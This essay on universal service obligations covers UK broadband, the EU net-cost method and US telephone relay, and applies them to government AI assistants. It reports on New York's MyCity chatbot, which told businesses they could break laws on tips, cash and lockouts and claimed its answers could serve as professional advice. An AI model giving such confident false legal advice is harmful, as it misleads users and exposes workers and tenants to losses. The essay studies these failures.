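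The case for a cap is still strong. ISPreview's *Biannual April 2026 Progress Update on BT's 10Mbps UK Broadband USO* (2026) noted that connecting some areas could cost £1 million to £2 million. A million pounds would cover the full £3,400 for 294 other homes, and BT's customers would have to pay it. The government expected the obligation to cover about 99.8% of premises under this threshold, according to *Broadband universal service obligation (USO)*, a page on the construction industry wiki Designing Buildings. The other 0.2% is about 60,000 of the country's roughly 30 million homes.

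ISPreview's *Government pledges to help tackle huge broadband USO quotes* (2020) reported that by October 2020 BT had quoted some of those households tens or even hundreds of thousands of pounds, and that the digital minister, Matt Warman, had asked Ofcom and BT to find a solution.

A household's bill depends heavily on whether its neighbours want a connection too. Suppose the shared cable for a lane costs £12,000 and each house costs another £500 to join. If one household applies alone, the work costs £12,500, BT contributes £3,400, and the household pays £9,100. If four apply together, the work costs £14,000, BT contributes £13,600, and each household pays £100. BT now splits the excess cost automatically if it comes to less than £5,000 per premises, even if only some of the neighbours have asked. Applying together saves little where the neighbours are miles away.

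### Who is still below the floor

The number of people below the floor depends heavily on which technologies count. *Gigabit broadband reaches 90 Percent of UK as 5G tops 97 Percent* (Jackson, 2026) reported Ofcom's latest figures on December 1, 2026. The satellite figure comes from Ofcom's *Connected Nations update* (2026).

| Connections that count | UK premises below the floor | Date of data |
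|---|---|---|
| Fixed lines only | 294,000 | July 2026 |
| Fixed lines, mobile and other land-based wireless | 41,000 | July 2026 |
| All of these, plus satellite within the price limit | 4,000 | January 2026 |

The choice of whether to count wireless also explains some alarming regional figures. Consumer Scotland, the statutory consumer body, counted 51,211 Scottish premises below the floor, 43,602 of them rural (Jackson, 2026, *Report calls for immediate Gov review of UK broadband USO*). Ofcom, which treats premises with adequate wireless as served, counts about 9,000.

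BT had built 9,452 connections under the obligation by October 2026, with 128 more in progress, ISPreview reported. In May 2017, before the obligation existed, 1.1 million premises lacked this level of service, according to Ofcom's *Implementing the Broadband Universal Service Obligation*. BT's connections under the obligation equal less than 1% of that number. Ordinary commercial building and separate public subsidies account for most of the rest. The figure slightly understates the obligation's effect, because it leaves out applicants who accepted a mobile connection from BT's sister brand EE, and because the threat of a request may have encouraged some building. Even so, the obligation connected too few premises to have raised the national average much.

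When the UK government designed the obligation, it doubted that satellites could meet the floor, as it explained in *A new broadband Universal Service*. Starlink's satellites orbit much lower than older ones, which reduces the delay, and its prices have fallen. By July 2026 its 100 Mbit/s package cost £40 a month, or £50 with the equipment, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Confirms Starlink is Viable Option for 10Mbps UK Broadband USO* (2026). Applicants told the site that BT had turned them down because they could get Starlink, and Ofcom confirmed that the service meets the criteria. The number of connections BT had in progress fell from 461 in April to 128 in October. Starlink is a likely reason, though the number has always fluctuated.

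The law is technology neutral, meaning that it specifies a result and accepts any method that achieves it. This gave about 35,000 premises an acceptable option years before anyone would have laid a cable to them. It also left them dependent on the prices of one company, Starlink, which has no universal service duty. Starlink's prices vary, it adds a congestion charge in some places, and tall trees around a house may block the signal. If the price goes above the limit, the household can apply to BT again and join the queue. An agency that met its language duty by pointing people to a commercial translation app would expose them to the same risk.

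In July 2026 someone asked Ofcom where the last 4,000 premises were. Ofcom refused to say, on the ground that the law bars it from disclosing information it collected from particular businesses (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people left over are scattered at random or concentrated in a few poor valleys. A government that runs its own assistant has much less excuse for withholding the equivalent figures, broken down by language and format.

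### How a floor ages

The minimum speed has stayed the same since 2020, while nearly everyone else's connection has become faster. Jackson reports that 98% of premises can now get at least 30 Mbit/s and that 90% of homes can get a gigabit, a hundred times the floor. The consumer group Which? told the government's 2023 consultation that average download speeds had risen 140% since the obligation was conceived, so the floor had fallen by more than half relative to the average. thinkbroadband's *Ofcom Connected Nations Report 2025* reports a further 28% rise in a single year. At that rate, a fixed floor falls by half relative to the average in under three years. The data allowance was modest from the start, since the average British connection was already using more than 400 gigabytes a month in 2020.

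The price limit was £45 at launch and has since risen by about a third, roughly in line with consumer prices. Starlink, at £50, would have exceeded the original limit but falls within the current one. The service floor has not changed. Both the higher price limit and the fixed floor have reduced the number of people who can claim against BT.

The floor mostly determines who qualifies for an upgrade, because BT found that its upgrades usually end in a full-fibre line capable of a gigabit. A household with 9 Mbit/s may get one of the best connections in the country at BT's expense, while a household with 11 Mbit/s gets nothing. Raising the floor to 30 Mbit/s would roughly double the number of premises below it on fixed lines, to about 600,000, though counting wireless and satellite would reduce that figure. A reader commenting under ISPreview's April article fairly objected that the obligation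 exists so that people can bank online and use government services, for which 10 Mbit/s is still enough, and was never supposed to give a farm the same broadband as a suburb.

Parliament foresaw the problem and let the government ask Ofcom to review the obligation once three-quarters of premises subscribe to a service of at least 30 Mbit/s. Ofcom announced in December 2024 that take-up had reached this threshold. The government had consulted on a review in 2023, but a minister said in November 2025 that there would be no formal response to that consultation because the government had since changed, and that a review would begin "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Broadband* (2025). ISPreview (2026) reported that in July 2026 another new prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out to abolish DSIT, and that broadband policy moved to the culture department. Consumer Scotland called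 for an urgent review in September. Parliament had set no deadline for a review and no automatic increase if ministers did nothing.

Other countries have set different minimum speeds. Australia's network must support 25 Mbit/s down and 5 up, while Spain wrote 1 Mbit/s into a 2011 law, according to the World Bank's *Telecommunications Universal Access / Universal Service*. The European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's main telecoms law since 2018, sets no single speed. Each member state has to define adequate broadband in light of the minimum bandwidth that most of its consumers have, and the connection must at least support a list of uses that includes email, job searching, internet banking, video calls and online government services. This standard goes out of date more slowly than a fixed speed because most of those uses need more bandwidth as websites get larger, though someone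 still has to measure the bandwidth required.

A floor for an assistant could become outdated even faster. Suppose a government requires at least 90% of answers about benefits to be correct in every language, when English also scores 90%. After two model upgrades, English scores 99% and Punjabi still scores 90%. Punjabi speakers are now ten times as likely as English speakers to get a wrong answer, and the agency has broken no rule. A limit on the gap between languages would prevent this. The government would still need an absolute minimum, because an agency could otherwise close the gap by letting the English answers get worse.

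### Calculating the net cost

Providers have an obvious interest in exaggerating what an obligation costs them. The European Code therefore sets out a method for checking, which works like this:

1. Calculate what it costs the provider to operate with the obligation, after any revenue from the customers concerned.
2. Calculate what the same provider would spend without it. This leaves out only the customers and services it would have chosen to drop.
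3. Subtract the second figure from the first.
4. Subtract the benefits the obligation brings the provider, including intangible ones, such as a brand that people know because it operates everywhere.
5. Have the regulator, or an auditor independent of the provider, verify the result.
6. Decide whether the remaining cost is an unfair burden on this provider. If it is, the state can compensate the provider from public funds or share the cost among companies in the industry.

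A net cost above zero doesn't by itself entitle a provider to compensation. In a Belgian case in 2010, the EU's Court of Justice held that a burden is unfair if it is excessive for the particular company, given its equipment, finances and market share. In Spain, the competition authority makes this judgment and then divides the cost among operators with revenue above €100 million.

The intangible benefits can decide whether a fund is needed. Ofcom concluded in 2006 that BT's older obligation, for telephones, cost the company roughly £57 million to £74 million a year and brought it benefits of £59 million to £64 million. On those figures BT might have been making money from the obligation, and Ofcom saw no need for a fund. Nobody can observe what a brand would be worth without the obligation, so the regulator and the company argue about an estimate.

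### The net cost of another language

The method carries over quite easily to a government assistant, as an example with invented figures shows. An agency spends £10 million a year on answering the public, including interpreters for telephone calls. A new duty requires its assistant to work in one more language. Translation, testing by fluent speakers and regular updates cost £400,000 a year. The agency saves £150,000 because some people no longer need an interpreted call, and another £50,000 because it receives fewer incorrectly completed forms.

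| Step | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Cost with the duty (£10,000,000 + £400,000 − £150,000) | £10,250,000 |
| Cost without the duty | £10,000,000 |
| Difference | £250,000 |
| Other benefits to the agency | £50,000 |
| **Net cost** | **£200,000** |

The duty costs £200,000, half of what a budget request for "£400,000 for translation" would suggest. Whether that is an unfair burden depends on the agency's budget for answering the public. It is 2% of this agency's budget, but it would be 40% for a small authority that spent £500,000, which would have a good claim on a common pool.

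The net cost of adding a language should exclude benefits that people claim because the new service showed them they were already entitled to them. The legislature has already decided to pay those benefits, and counting them, as a finance ministry may want to, would make the language look more expensive the better it worked. The saving on interpreters is also misleading where the earlier service was bad. People who had given up telephoning make no calls for the new service to replace, so the net cost looks highest for the communities that the agency had served worst.

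The calculation counts only the provider's costs and benefits, so it also leaves out what the claimant gains from understanding the rules. A government can use it to work out how much to pay an agency for supporting a language, but not to decide whether the language is worth supporting.

### What a cap per user would do

A finance ministry might copy the £3,400 cap and set a maximum net cost per user. That would badly disadvantage small language groups, because preparing and testing a language costs about the same for 200 users as for 8,000, while the savings grow with the number of users. Suppose the agency in the example has 4,000 users of the new language, so its £200,000 of savings and other benefits comes to £50 per user.

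| Users a year | Cost of the language | Savings and benefits | Net cost | Net cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 | £0 | £0 |
| 4,000 | £400,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 | £50 |
| 1,000 | £400,000 | £50,000 | £350,000 | £350 |
| 200 | £400,000 | £10,000 | £390,000 | £1,950 |

A cap of £100 per user would exclude every language with fewer than about 2,700 users. The group of 1,000 would be £250,000 short. A household can pay its own £1,600 for a cable, but one Punjabi speaker can't buy an accurate Punjabi service alone. She would have to persuade hundreds of strangers to contribute, and each of them would be better off letting the others pay.

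Pooling helps more here than on a remote lane. If the tax office, the benefits office and the licensing authority share translators, a glossary and a testing team, they can spread much of the fixed cost over all their users. A government that wants a cap should apply it to this shared service, not to each agency separately.

Human interpreters may be a better choice for very small groups. In the example, the agency saved £150,000 on interpreters across 4,000 users, or £37.50 each. At that rate, interpreters for 200 people would cost £7,500 a year, compared with £400,000 to prepare the assistant. Interpreters are cheaper even for the group of 4,000, so the agency would have to justify the assistant there by what a telephone call can't provide, such as an answer at midnight or a written answer for someone who has lost their hearing. A technology-neutral duty would let the agency choose interpreters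 for a small language, provided that the floor also limited how long people wait for one.

The agency should therefore use the cap to choose its method, and a person whose language costs more than the cap to serve should still get an answer she can understand. British broadband had no such fallback for households that couldn't pay the excess, until a satellite company happened to supply one. Wales has gone further by not making public bodies' Welsh-language duties depend on a maximum cost per speaker.

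## New York City's business chatbot and the accuracy of official advice

Unlike a household with slow broadband, someone who gets a wrong answer about the law from a government's AI assistant usually can't tell there is a problem, because she asked about something she didn't know. New York City kept a chatbot online for nearly two years after journalists showed that it was advising businesses to break the law.

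### From launch to closure

The city put the MyCity chatbot online in September 2023 for people who ran a business or wanted to start one, and Mayor Eric Adams presented it to the press on October 16. It used Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 pages of the city's business website. In the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the event, Adams argued that users would get the right answers because the city had confined the bot to "what we know is accurate information". A reporter asked why the chatbot was starting in English when a quarter of New Yorkers aren't proficient in the language, and Adams promised other languages later. Officials did not say how much the chatbot cost.

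On March 29, 2024, the non-profit newsroom The Markup published its tests of the bot jointly with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* reported the first five errors below. A week later, Allen (2024) reported the sixth for Reuters in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law in New York City |
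|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 law |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | No, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
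| Do any rules require notice of changes to staff schedules? | No | Yes |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour from the start of 2024 |

All these errors favour a business or landlord over a worker, tenant or customer. This is partly because the journalists asked about rules that restrict businesses, so most mistakes could only favour the business. Still, a restaurant owner who followed the advice on tips would have risked a penalty, and the waiters would have lost money because of a chatbot they had never used.

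The bot was also inconsistent. It once gave a Markup reporter the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten of the newsroom's staff asked the same question, all ten got a wrong answer. The city advised users to check answers against the links provided, but many answers had no links.

Adams conceded the errors but kept the bot online, arguing that no one can fix a new technology until real users have tried it. The city strengthened its warnings and told businesses not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), a reporter then asked the bot whether businesses could use it for professional advice, and it answered yes. Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade body for the city's restaurants, told Reuters that having to check the bot's answers with his lawyers defeated its purpose.

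In March 2025 the city extended the bot to general questions about its services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it was still unreliable that summer. In July and August users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The technology office said that negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses, while the auditors put it at 71% of ratings. Both figures appear to be based on roughly the same 50 negative ratings. Neither is a good measure of accuracy, because users who rate answers may be unusually annoyed, and others may have believed a false answer and left without rating it.

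The office also claimed accuracy above 95%. The auditors objected that it had divided by the number of prompts it recorded as answered. They said that dividing by the number of questions asked gave between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. For example, if users asked 1,000 questions and the system recorded answers to 920, of which 880 were right, the office could report 96% accuracy, although only 88% of the questions got a right answer.

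The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, closed the bot to save money. In January 2026 he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the wider MyCity programme more than $100 million. The bot was offline by February 4. Mamdani acknowledged that the saving, about 0.004% of the city's $12 billion budget gap, would not close the gap. A member of his transition team had noticed the bot in press coverage. No rule had required the city to suspend it, however high its error rate.

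### Why the answers were wrong

Neither Microsoft nor the city explained the errors, so their causes must partly be inferred. When a chatbot searches a fixed set of pages, the search can fail because the user's words differ from the official ones, or because no page in the set covers the rule. The model may then answer from what it learned in training. A claim that no rule exists is especially risky, because a search that finds nothing can't establish it. The bot made such a claim when it answered that New York had no regulations requiring businesses to accept cash.

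Adams's safeguard stopped the chatbot from searching the open internet, but it couldn't remove what the model had already learned from it. Some of the bot's wrong answers would have been right elsewhere, because no federal law makes shops accept cash and landlords in many states can refuse vouchers. A model's training text probably contains those general rules far more often than New York's exceptions. The minimum wage answer had been right until the end of 2023, which suggests the bot relied on an old page or old training data. DSIT cites frequent changes to official pages as a reason to use retrieval instead of retraining a model, but retrieval helps only if someone updates the page.

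Questions with false premises cause a different kind of error. An owner who asks "What share of my staff's tips can I keep?" assumes the law allows it. The search finds passages about tips and the minimum wage, and a model trained to be helpful may produce a percentage when it should first correct the assumption.

Small changes in wording also affected the answers. The auditors got no useful answer when they asked about "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but got a detailed one when they moved "kid" to the end. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording may disproportionately affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

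GOV.UK Chat has more safeguards against wrong answers. It checks drafts, links to its sources, and can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question when the answer depends on a fact they haven't mentioned. Newer models and the team's own work raised accuracy from 76% to 90% between its two public pilots, according to The Register's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, but the average answer then took 10.7 seconds, which users found too slow. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that people asked 26,000 questions across the pilots. At 90% accuracy, a service that received that many questions would still get 2,600 of them wrong or incomplete.

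Many of those answers would be partly right. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a reported case in which GOV.UK Chat omitted a threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to tell whether it applied. The official source was sound, but a correct general rule can mislead someone who falls under an exception.

### When officials approve every answer

Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, found the same problem in tools that can't make up answers. Their main example in *Automated Agencies* (2023) was the Interactive Tax Assistant on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website, which asks a fixed series of questions and then displays an answer that officials have approved in advance. Some of those answers still depart from the law. Blank and Osofsky call the cause "simplexity", meaning that the government presents complicated law as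 simple without simplifying the law itself.

In one of their examples, a university offers a swimmer a scholarship as long as she remains eligible to compete, which includes meeting fitness requirements. She may also have to help with fundraising. Her parents want to know whether the scholarship is taxable. The tool asks how much of it was payment for services she had to perform to receive it. They think of the swim meets and the fundraising, select "All", and learn that the scholarship is taxable.

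That may be wrong. In a 1977 ruling, the IRS treated an athletic scholarship as tax-free if the university would not cancel it when the student couldn't take part, for instance because of an injury. The tool has no question about this. Because "services" looks like an everyday word, the family makes a legal judgment without knowing it and may pay tax the student doesn't owe.

The tool can also err in the taxpayer's favour. In another example, it tells a car salesman that he can deduct the cost of a business degree, although the IRS has often challenged such deductions and courts have ruled both ways. The tool's answer doesn't bind the IRS, which can audit him and demand the tax with interest and possibly a penalty. Cauble (2025) notes in *Exceptional Cases* that if the swimmer discovers the mistake too late to amend her return, her reliance on the tool won't get her more time.

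Blank and Osofsky interviewed officials at several agencies in 2021. One said the content could never be inaccurate because the agency had approved all of it. Some believed that users didn't rely on the tools at all, which is hard to reconcile with how agencies promote them and with answers that address the user as "you". ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), a set of recommendations from the federal body that commissioned the research, warned that answers which seem personal may lead people to rely on them too much. Most people can't afford a lawyer to check the answers, so they see only the simplified version of the law. People who pay for help may still get advice based on simplified guidance. When Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers what they would consult on a hypothetical question, 59% mentioned informal IRS guidance or the IRS website.

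The case for simplification is nevertheless strong. IRS staff answered only 11% of calls in 2021, and the full written guidance can run to hundreds of pages, which is no use to someone who stops reading early. The tool received more than five million visits in 2020 and gives reliable answers to simple questions, such as when a return is due. The IRS first built it for its own telephone staff, who had been giving callers conflicting answers.

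Adding detail doesn't always help, either. Cauble asked two groups whether a man with breathing difficulties could deduct the cost of a trip out of a smoke-filled city, taken on his doctor's advice. Of the 176 people who read extracts from the IRS booklet, 77% concluded that he couldn't, compared with 53% of the 174 who worked through the tool's questions. The format changed what people believed, but the law is unsettled, so the result doesn't show which format was better. In other cases, Cauble found that the booklet included irrelevant details that could mislead readers. The best compromise is probably a short answer followed by a sentence on who it may not apply to. For the swimmer's parents, one line about injury would have been enough without the rest of the ruling.

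### The most favourable lawful option

An accurate answer can still serve the agency better than the claimant. Suppose the woman with the back injury asks which lawful choice would leave her with the most money. A hypothetical benefit pays £600 a month from the day she claims, but deducts 55p for every pound of wages she receives in the first month. Her final wages of £1,000 will arrive in five days.

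If she claims today, she gets £50 for the first month. If she waits six days, she loses about £120 of benefit but gets the full £600 for her first month. After 36 days, she will have received £170 if she claims today or £600 if she waits. The answer "You can claim as soon as you stop work" is correct and would pass any accuracy test, but following it now could cost her £430.

The agency's usual caution about giving advice is partly justified here, since she may have misstated her payday. An official told Blank and Osofsky that "we don't typically tell users how to act" and described the agency's content as somewhat neutral. But leaving out the comparison favors the agency when it keeps the £430. Blank and Osofsky's earlier article on plain-language tax guidance, whose abstract appears on The Living Library, lists a greater ability to collect revenue among the possible benefits of simplexity.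 This can happen without any official intending it, because an agency hears quickly about answers that cost it money but rarely about those that cost a claimant money she didn't know she could have.

When the legislature leaves a choice to the claimant, it has agreed to pay for either option. The assistant can therefore help her choose, even though taxpayers might object that a public service shouldn't help people claim as much public money as possible. People with welfare advisers already have both options explained to them. The assistant should at least tell her that the date matters, show the sums for the facts she has given, and leave the decision to her.

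The duty should be narrower where the law is uncertain. A tax adviser may tell a client that an aggressive position has a one-in-three chance of surviving in court, but a tax authority need not help people design arrangements it would challenge. It should tell them that the point is disputed and how to get a ruling. The most favourable option must also be lawful, and the owner who asked about tips needed to be told that even if he was hoping for a different answer.

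### What an accuracy floor would need

A legal minimum for accuracy, like the one for broadband speed, would first need a test set. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) offers 22,066 questions about British government services, with answers based on the text of GOV.UK. It is useful for comparing models, but questions built from official pages can't reveal a rule that the pages omit. A government should draw its test from questions people have asked in chat logs, on the telephone and at advice charities, and keep the misspellings and false premises. The test should include questions that the system refused to answer. Testers should ask each question several times, and the developers shouldn't see all the questions in advance.

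Lawyers independent of the agency should write the model answers from the law itself. Cauble quotes Blank and Osofsky's report that officials often judged their tools effective because the answers matched the agency's own summaries, a standard that the answer given to the swimmer's parents would meet.

The agency should also report results by group, because an average can hide errors about exceptions as easily as errors in a minority language. If five people in 100 fall under an exception, a tool that always states the general rule scores 95% and would pass a 90% floor, even though it is wrong for all five.

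New York could not have reported results by group. At a council hearing in September 2024, its technology chief, Matthew Fraser, said the city recorded the questions and the accuracy of the answers but nothing about who the users were (citymeetings.nyc, *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity*, 2024). Leaving out that information protects users' privacy, which a benefits office has even more reason to guard than a business portal does. Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies study their users' income, education, race and disabilities. An agency can do this with volunteers and paid testers, without identifying everyone who asks a question. It can also word the same question in several ways, as the auditors did with the summer camp.

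Measuring accuracy for a small group takes as many test questions as measuring it for a large one. If one question in a thousand comes from a particular group, or is in a particular language, a representative sample of 26,000 contains only 26 such questions. An accuracy of 90% measured on 26 questions has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about two points on 1,000 questions.

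People also need a right to rely on the answer. Shortly before The Markup published its tests, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned at a panel that an Air Canada chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said. A Canadian tribunal had made the airline pay about C$650 in damages, but a government can often avoid paying when its advice is wrong.

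The usual objection to letting people rely on official advice is that a wrong answer would then override the law, and some people would get more than the legislature allowed. Cauble thinks letting people rely on such advice is probably untenable, though she is unhappy about leaving honest users without a remedy. But the objection applies only to some errors, and most remedies don't require the agency to treat the wrong answer as law.

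| The wrong answer | What the user or others lose | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't qualify, though she does | Money the law grants her | A late claim, with arrears |
| She qualifies, though she doesn't | Repayment, interest, perhaps a penalty | No penalty or interest, and time to repay |
| She qualifies, and she spends money because of it | A cost she would have avoided | Compensation for that cost |
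| A business may do something unlawful | Tips, a home or access to a shop | The victim recovers the loss, and the city doesn't fine the business |

The first remedy should be the least controversial, because it pays only what the legislature had already promised. In the last case, the owner's right to rely on the city's advice must not deprive the waiter of the tips the owner took. If the owner can't repay them, the city should, because it made the mistake.

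Blank and Osofsky would let users hold an agency to statements that are the same for everyone. When an answer depends on what a user enters, they would protect the user only from penalties. Cauble doubts that the IRS tool belongs in the second group, because the agency wrote every question and can foresee every path. A generative assistant clearly belongs there, because nobody can predict exactly what it will write.

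Cauble's comparison with letter rulings suggests a way to extend the protection. For a fee, a taxpayer can get a letter ruling from the IRS on a planned transaction, and she can generally rely on it if she has disclosed all the relevant facts. An assistant that asks follow-up questions could collect many of the same facts, and a saved transcript would show what the user had disclosed. The questions and transcript would also help deal with people who rely on an answer in bad faith, such as someone who deducts the cost of purely cosmetic false teeth after telling the tool only that the teeth were artificial.

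Agencies facing such liability might fill their answers with caveats or stop answering difficult questions. Declining to answer is sometimes right, if a person takes over. An agency could begin by taking responsibility for the assistant's answers on topics where it has passed the test, and send other questions to staff. Adams promised at the launch that the city would connect people to a person when the bot couldn't help.

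Finally, an accuracy floor needs a process for correcting errors. A user who reports an error should get a reply from a named office by a fixed date, and the agency should suspend any topic on which the tool's answers fall below the floor. New York's chatbot was still giving the false answer about cash six days after The Markup reported it. None of the federal agencies that Blank and Osofsky studied kept a public archive of changes to its tool's answers, so a user couldn't show what an answer had been on the day she relied on it.

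Fixing a chatbot doesn't correct the beliefs of people it has already misinformed. When New York closed its chatbot, it posted a notice that the beta test had ended and directed visitors to its main website, but a restaurant owner who had stopped accepting cash on the bot's advice needed to hear that the advice was wrong. The city's policy was to delete most chat data within 30 days, which protected privacy but made it hard to find people who had received bad answers. An agency could let users leave a contact address, stored apart from the conversation and used only for corrections.

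## Telephone relay services and access for disabled users

An accurate official answer is useless to someone who can't hear it, read it or make her question understood. American telephone law has dealt with this problem since 1990, when Title IV of the Americans with Disabilities Act required telephone companies to provide relay services. A relay service puts a third party into a call to convert speech into text or sign language and back. Congress gave relay a demanding standard, detailed rules and dedicated funding. A different law with a similar aim covers federal websites and software, including AI assistants, but it has no dedicated fund.

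### What a relay operator does

In the oldest form of relay, a deaf caller types on a text telephone, a machine that sends typed characters down an ordinary phone line. An operator reads the words aloud to the hearing person and types back the reply. The FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes newer forms that use the internet, and the FCC's *Order* (2026) sets the per-minute rates that providers receive from July 2026 to June 2027.

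| Service | What happens on the call | Payment per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Text relay on ordinary lines | An operator reads typed words aloud and types the replies | $9.17 |
| Speech-to-speech | An operator trained to understand people with speech disabilities repeats their words | $10.30 |
| Video relay | A sign language interpreter signs to one caller and speaks to the other | $4.35 to $8.61 |
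| Internet text relay | An operator or software converts between text and speech | $2.27 |
| Internet captions, with a human | The user listens and reads captions that a person helps to produce | $1.45 |
| Internet captions, automatic | The user listens and reads captions from speech recognition software | $0.95 |

The law requires that a relay user be able to communicate in a way that is "functionally equivalent" to the way a hearing person without a speech disability uses the telephone. The standard concerns what people can do with the service, so if a hearing customer can call her bank at midnight and discuss an overdraft in private, a deaf customer should be able to as well. Congress qualified the duty by requiring relay "to the extent possible and in the most efficient manner", which means cost is still a consideration.

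A standard this broad would be hard to enforce alone, so Congress added specific rules:

- relay operates every day, around the clock;
- users pay no more than they would for an equivalent voice call;
- operators can't refuse calls or limit their length;
- operators can't disclose a conversation, or keep a record of it after the call ends;
- operators can't intentionally alter what either person says.

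The FCC requires text relay providers to answer 85% of calls within 10 seconds, measured daily. Video relay providers have to answer only 80% within two minutes, measured monthly, so a provider can be slow every Monday morning and make up for it at night. The FCC tried to tighten the video rule in 2013, but a federal appeals court threw out the change a year later. Since 2000, the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* has also required operators to type at least 60 words a minute.

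Operators must relay everything verbatim unless the user asks for a summary. The operator therefore serves the preferences of the two callers. They decide what to say, and the fund that pays the operator has no influence over it. A benefits office can't have an operator tone down a complaint or leave out a claimant's awkward question.

In a relay call, an official works out the answer and an operator puts it into a form the user can follow. A government AI assistant does both jobs, but the relay rules suit only the operator's. When the assistant converts an answer into simple Punjabi or into speech, it should leave something out only if the user has asked for a summary. A ban on refusing calls would make less sense for the official's job, because an agency has good reason not to help someone forge a document.

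The ban on intrusion can also help fraudsters. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 2012, alleging that foreign fraudsters had placed up to 95% of the calls on its internet text relay service, many of them to cheat American shops. Operators read the fraudsters' messages aloud because the rules did not let them refuse. AT&T settled for $3.5 million.

The confidentiality rule, which bars relay providers from keeping the content of a call after it ends, would also need changing for an assistant. In 2024 the captioning company CaptionCall and its affiliate Sorenson agreed to a $34.6 million settlement after the FCC found that CaptionCall had kept call content. The rule is right for a private call to a friend, but a claimant needs to keep a copy of the official advice she relied on.

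### The relay fund and its record

Every carrier pays into the relay fund in proportion to its revenue, under a levy separate from the one for universal service. The FCC's 2026 order put the year's requirement at $1.861 billion. A $297 million surplus from the year before reduces the amount carriers must contribute to $1.563 billion, up from the $1.480 billion that the FCC (2025) required a year earlier. The levy for internet relay is 2.276% of revenue, or about 23 cents on a $10 telephone bill.

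A carrier pays the same amount into the relay fund whether its customers include a thousand relay users or none, so it has no financial reason to drive away users who are expensive to serve. A common pool would do the same for agencies that share an assistant.

Use of the fund has grown sharply. According to the FCC, captioned telephones on the internet carried about 29 million minutes in 2011 and 362 million in 2017. The average cost of a minute fell from $2.06 to $1.23 over that period, but the FCC's payment per minute rose from $1.76 to $1.95 because the FCC based it on what state programmes paid for a similar but much smaller service. By 2017, providers were receiving 58% more than their costs. On 362 million minutes, the excess would come to about $259 million a year.

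Payment by the minute also attracted outright fraud. In November 2009, when video relay earned providers roughly $390 an hour, the Justice Department charged 26 people with fraud. Prosecutors alleged that companies had paid people to make calls solely to generate minutes. The chief executive of one provider, Viable, pleaded guilty in 2010.

The FCC responded between 2011 and 2013 with safeguards that have burdened honest users and interpreters ever since. It banned interpreters from working at home, stopped paying for most calls from abroad, and required users to give their date of birth and part of their Social Security number for an identity check. In 2023 the FCC let interpreters handle up to 80% of a provider's minutes from home and relaxed the rule on foreign travel, but the travel change had not taken effect as of January 2026. If a government paid its assistant's vendor by the conversation,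 honest users could face similar safeguards.

Many states pay a flat fee for the oldest relay service, text relay on ordinary phone lines, so the cost per minute rises as people stop using it. The rate rose by almost 25% in 2026. In November 2025 the FCC proposed ending the requirement that states offer the service, citing declining use, according to the law firm Wiley's *Updates to Telecommunications Relay Services Accessibility Frameworks Promise Significant Changes* (2026). Internet services are faster and much cheaper, but text telephone users without an internet connection can't use them.

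### From human captioners to software

Before 2020, every internet-captioned call involved a human operator. The operator listened to the hearing caller and repeated the words into speech recognition software, which transcribed one trained voice more accurately than a stranger's. The FCC allowed fully automatic captions in 2018 and in 2020 certified the first companies to rely on them alone.

Software then quickly took over most captioning. The FCC's *TRS Fund Support for internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) reported that automatic captions accounted for 43.5% of minutes in 2022 and 74.6% in 2023, and that providers projected 84.5% for 2024. This was partly because users who were offered a choice increasingly picked automatic captions, which are usually faster because nobody has to repeat the words.

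Money was another reason. The FCC paid $1.30 a minute for both kinds of caption. In 2023 an automatic minute cost providers about $0.60 and a human-assisted minute $1.04, so they kept about $0.70 of each automatic minute and $0.26 of each human-assisted one. The effect on users was visible by that December, when people used human captioners for a substantially larger share of minutes where they could choose than where the provider chose for them.

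In 2024 the FCC set separate per-minute rates, which are now $0.95 for automatic service and $1.45 for human-assisted service. This narrowed the gap in profit, but companies still have a reason to steer people towards software. If costs match what providers projected for 2024 ($0.65 and $1.32), a company earns 30 cents on an automatic minute and 13 cents on a human-assisted one.

Evidence on accuracy mostly favours automation. In its January 2026 notice, the FCC cited results from its own testing laboratory and concluded that automatic captions "frequently approach or surpass the accuracy of human captioning". Organisations of deaf and hard-of-hearing people object to the use of averages. In their *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024), TDIforAccess, NAD and HLAA pointed out that one provider's 95% average came from laboratory tests, and argued that what matters is who gets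 the errors and when. Accents, background noise and unusual speech all make recognition harder.

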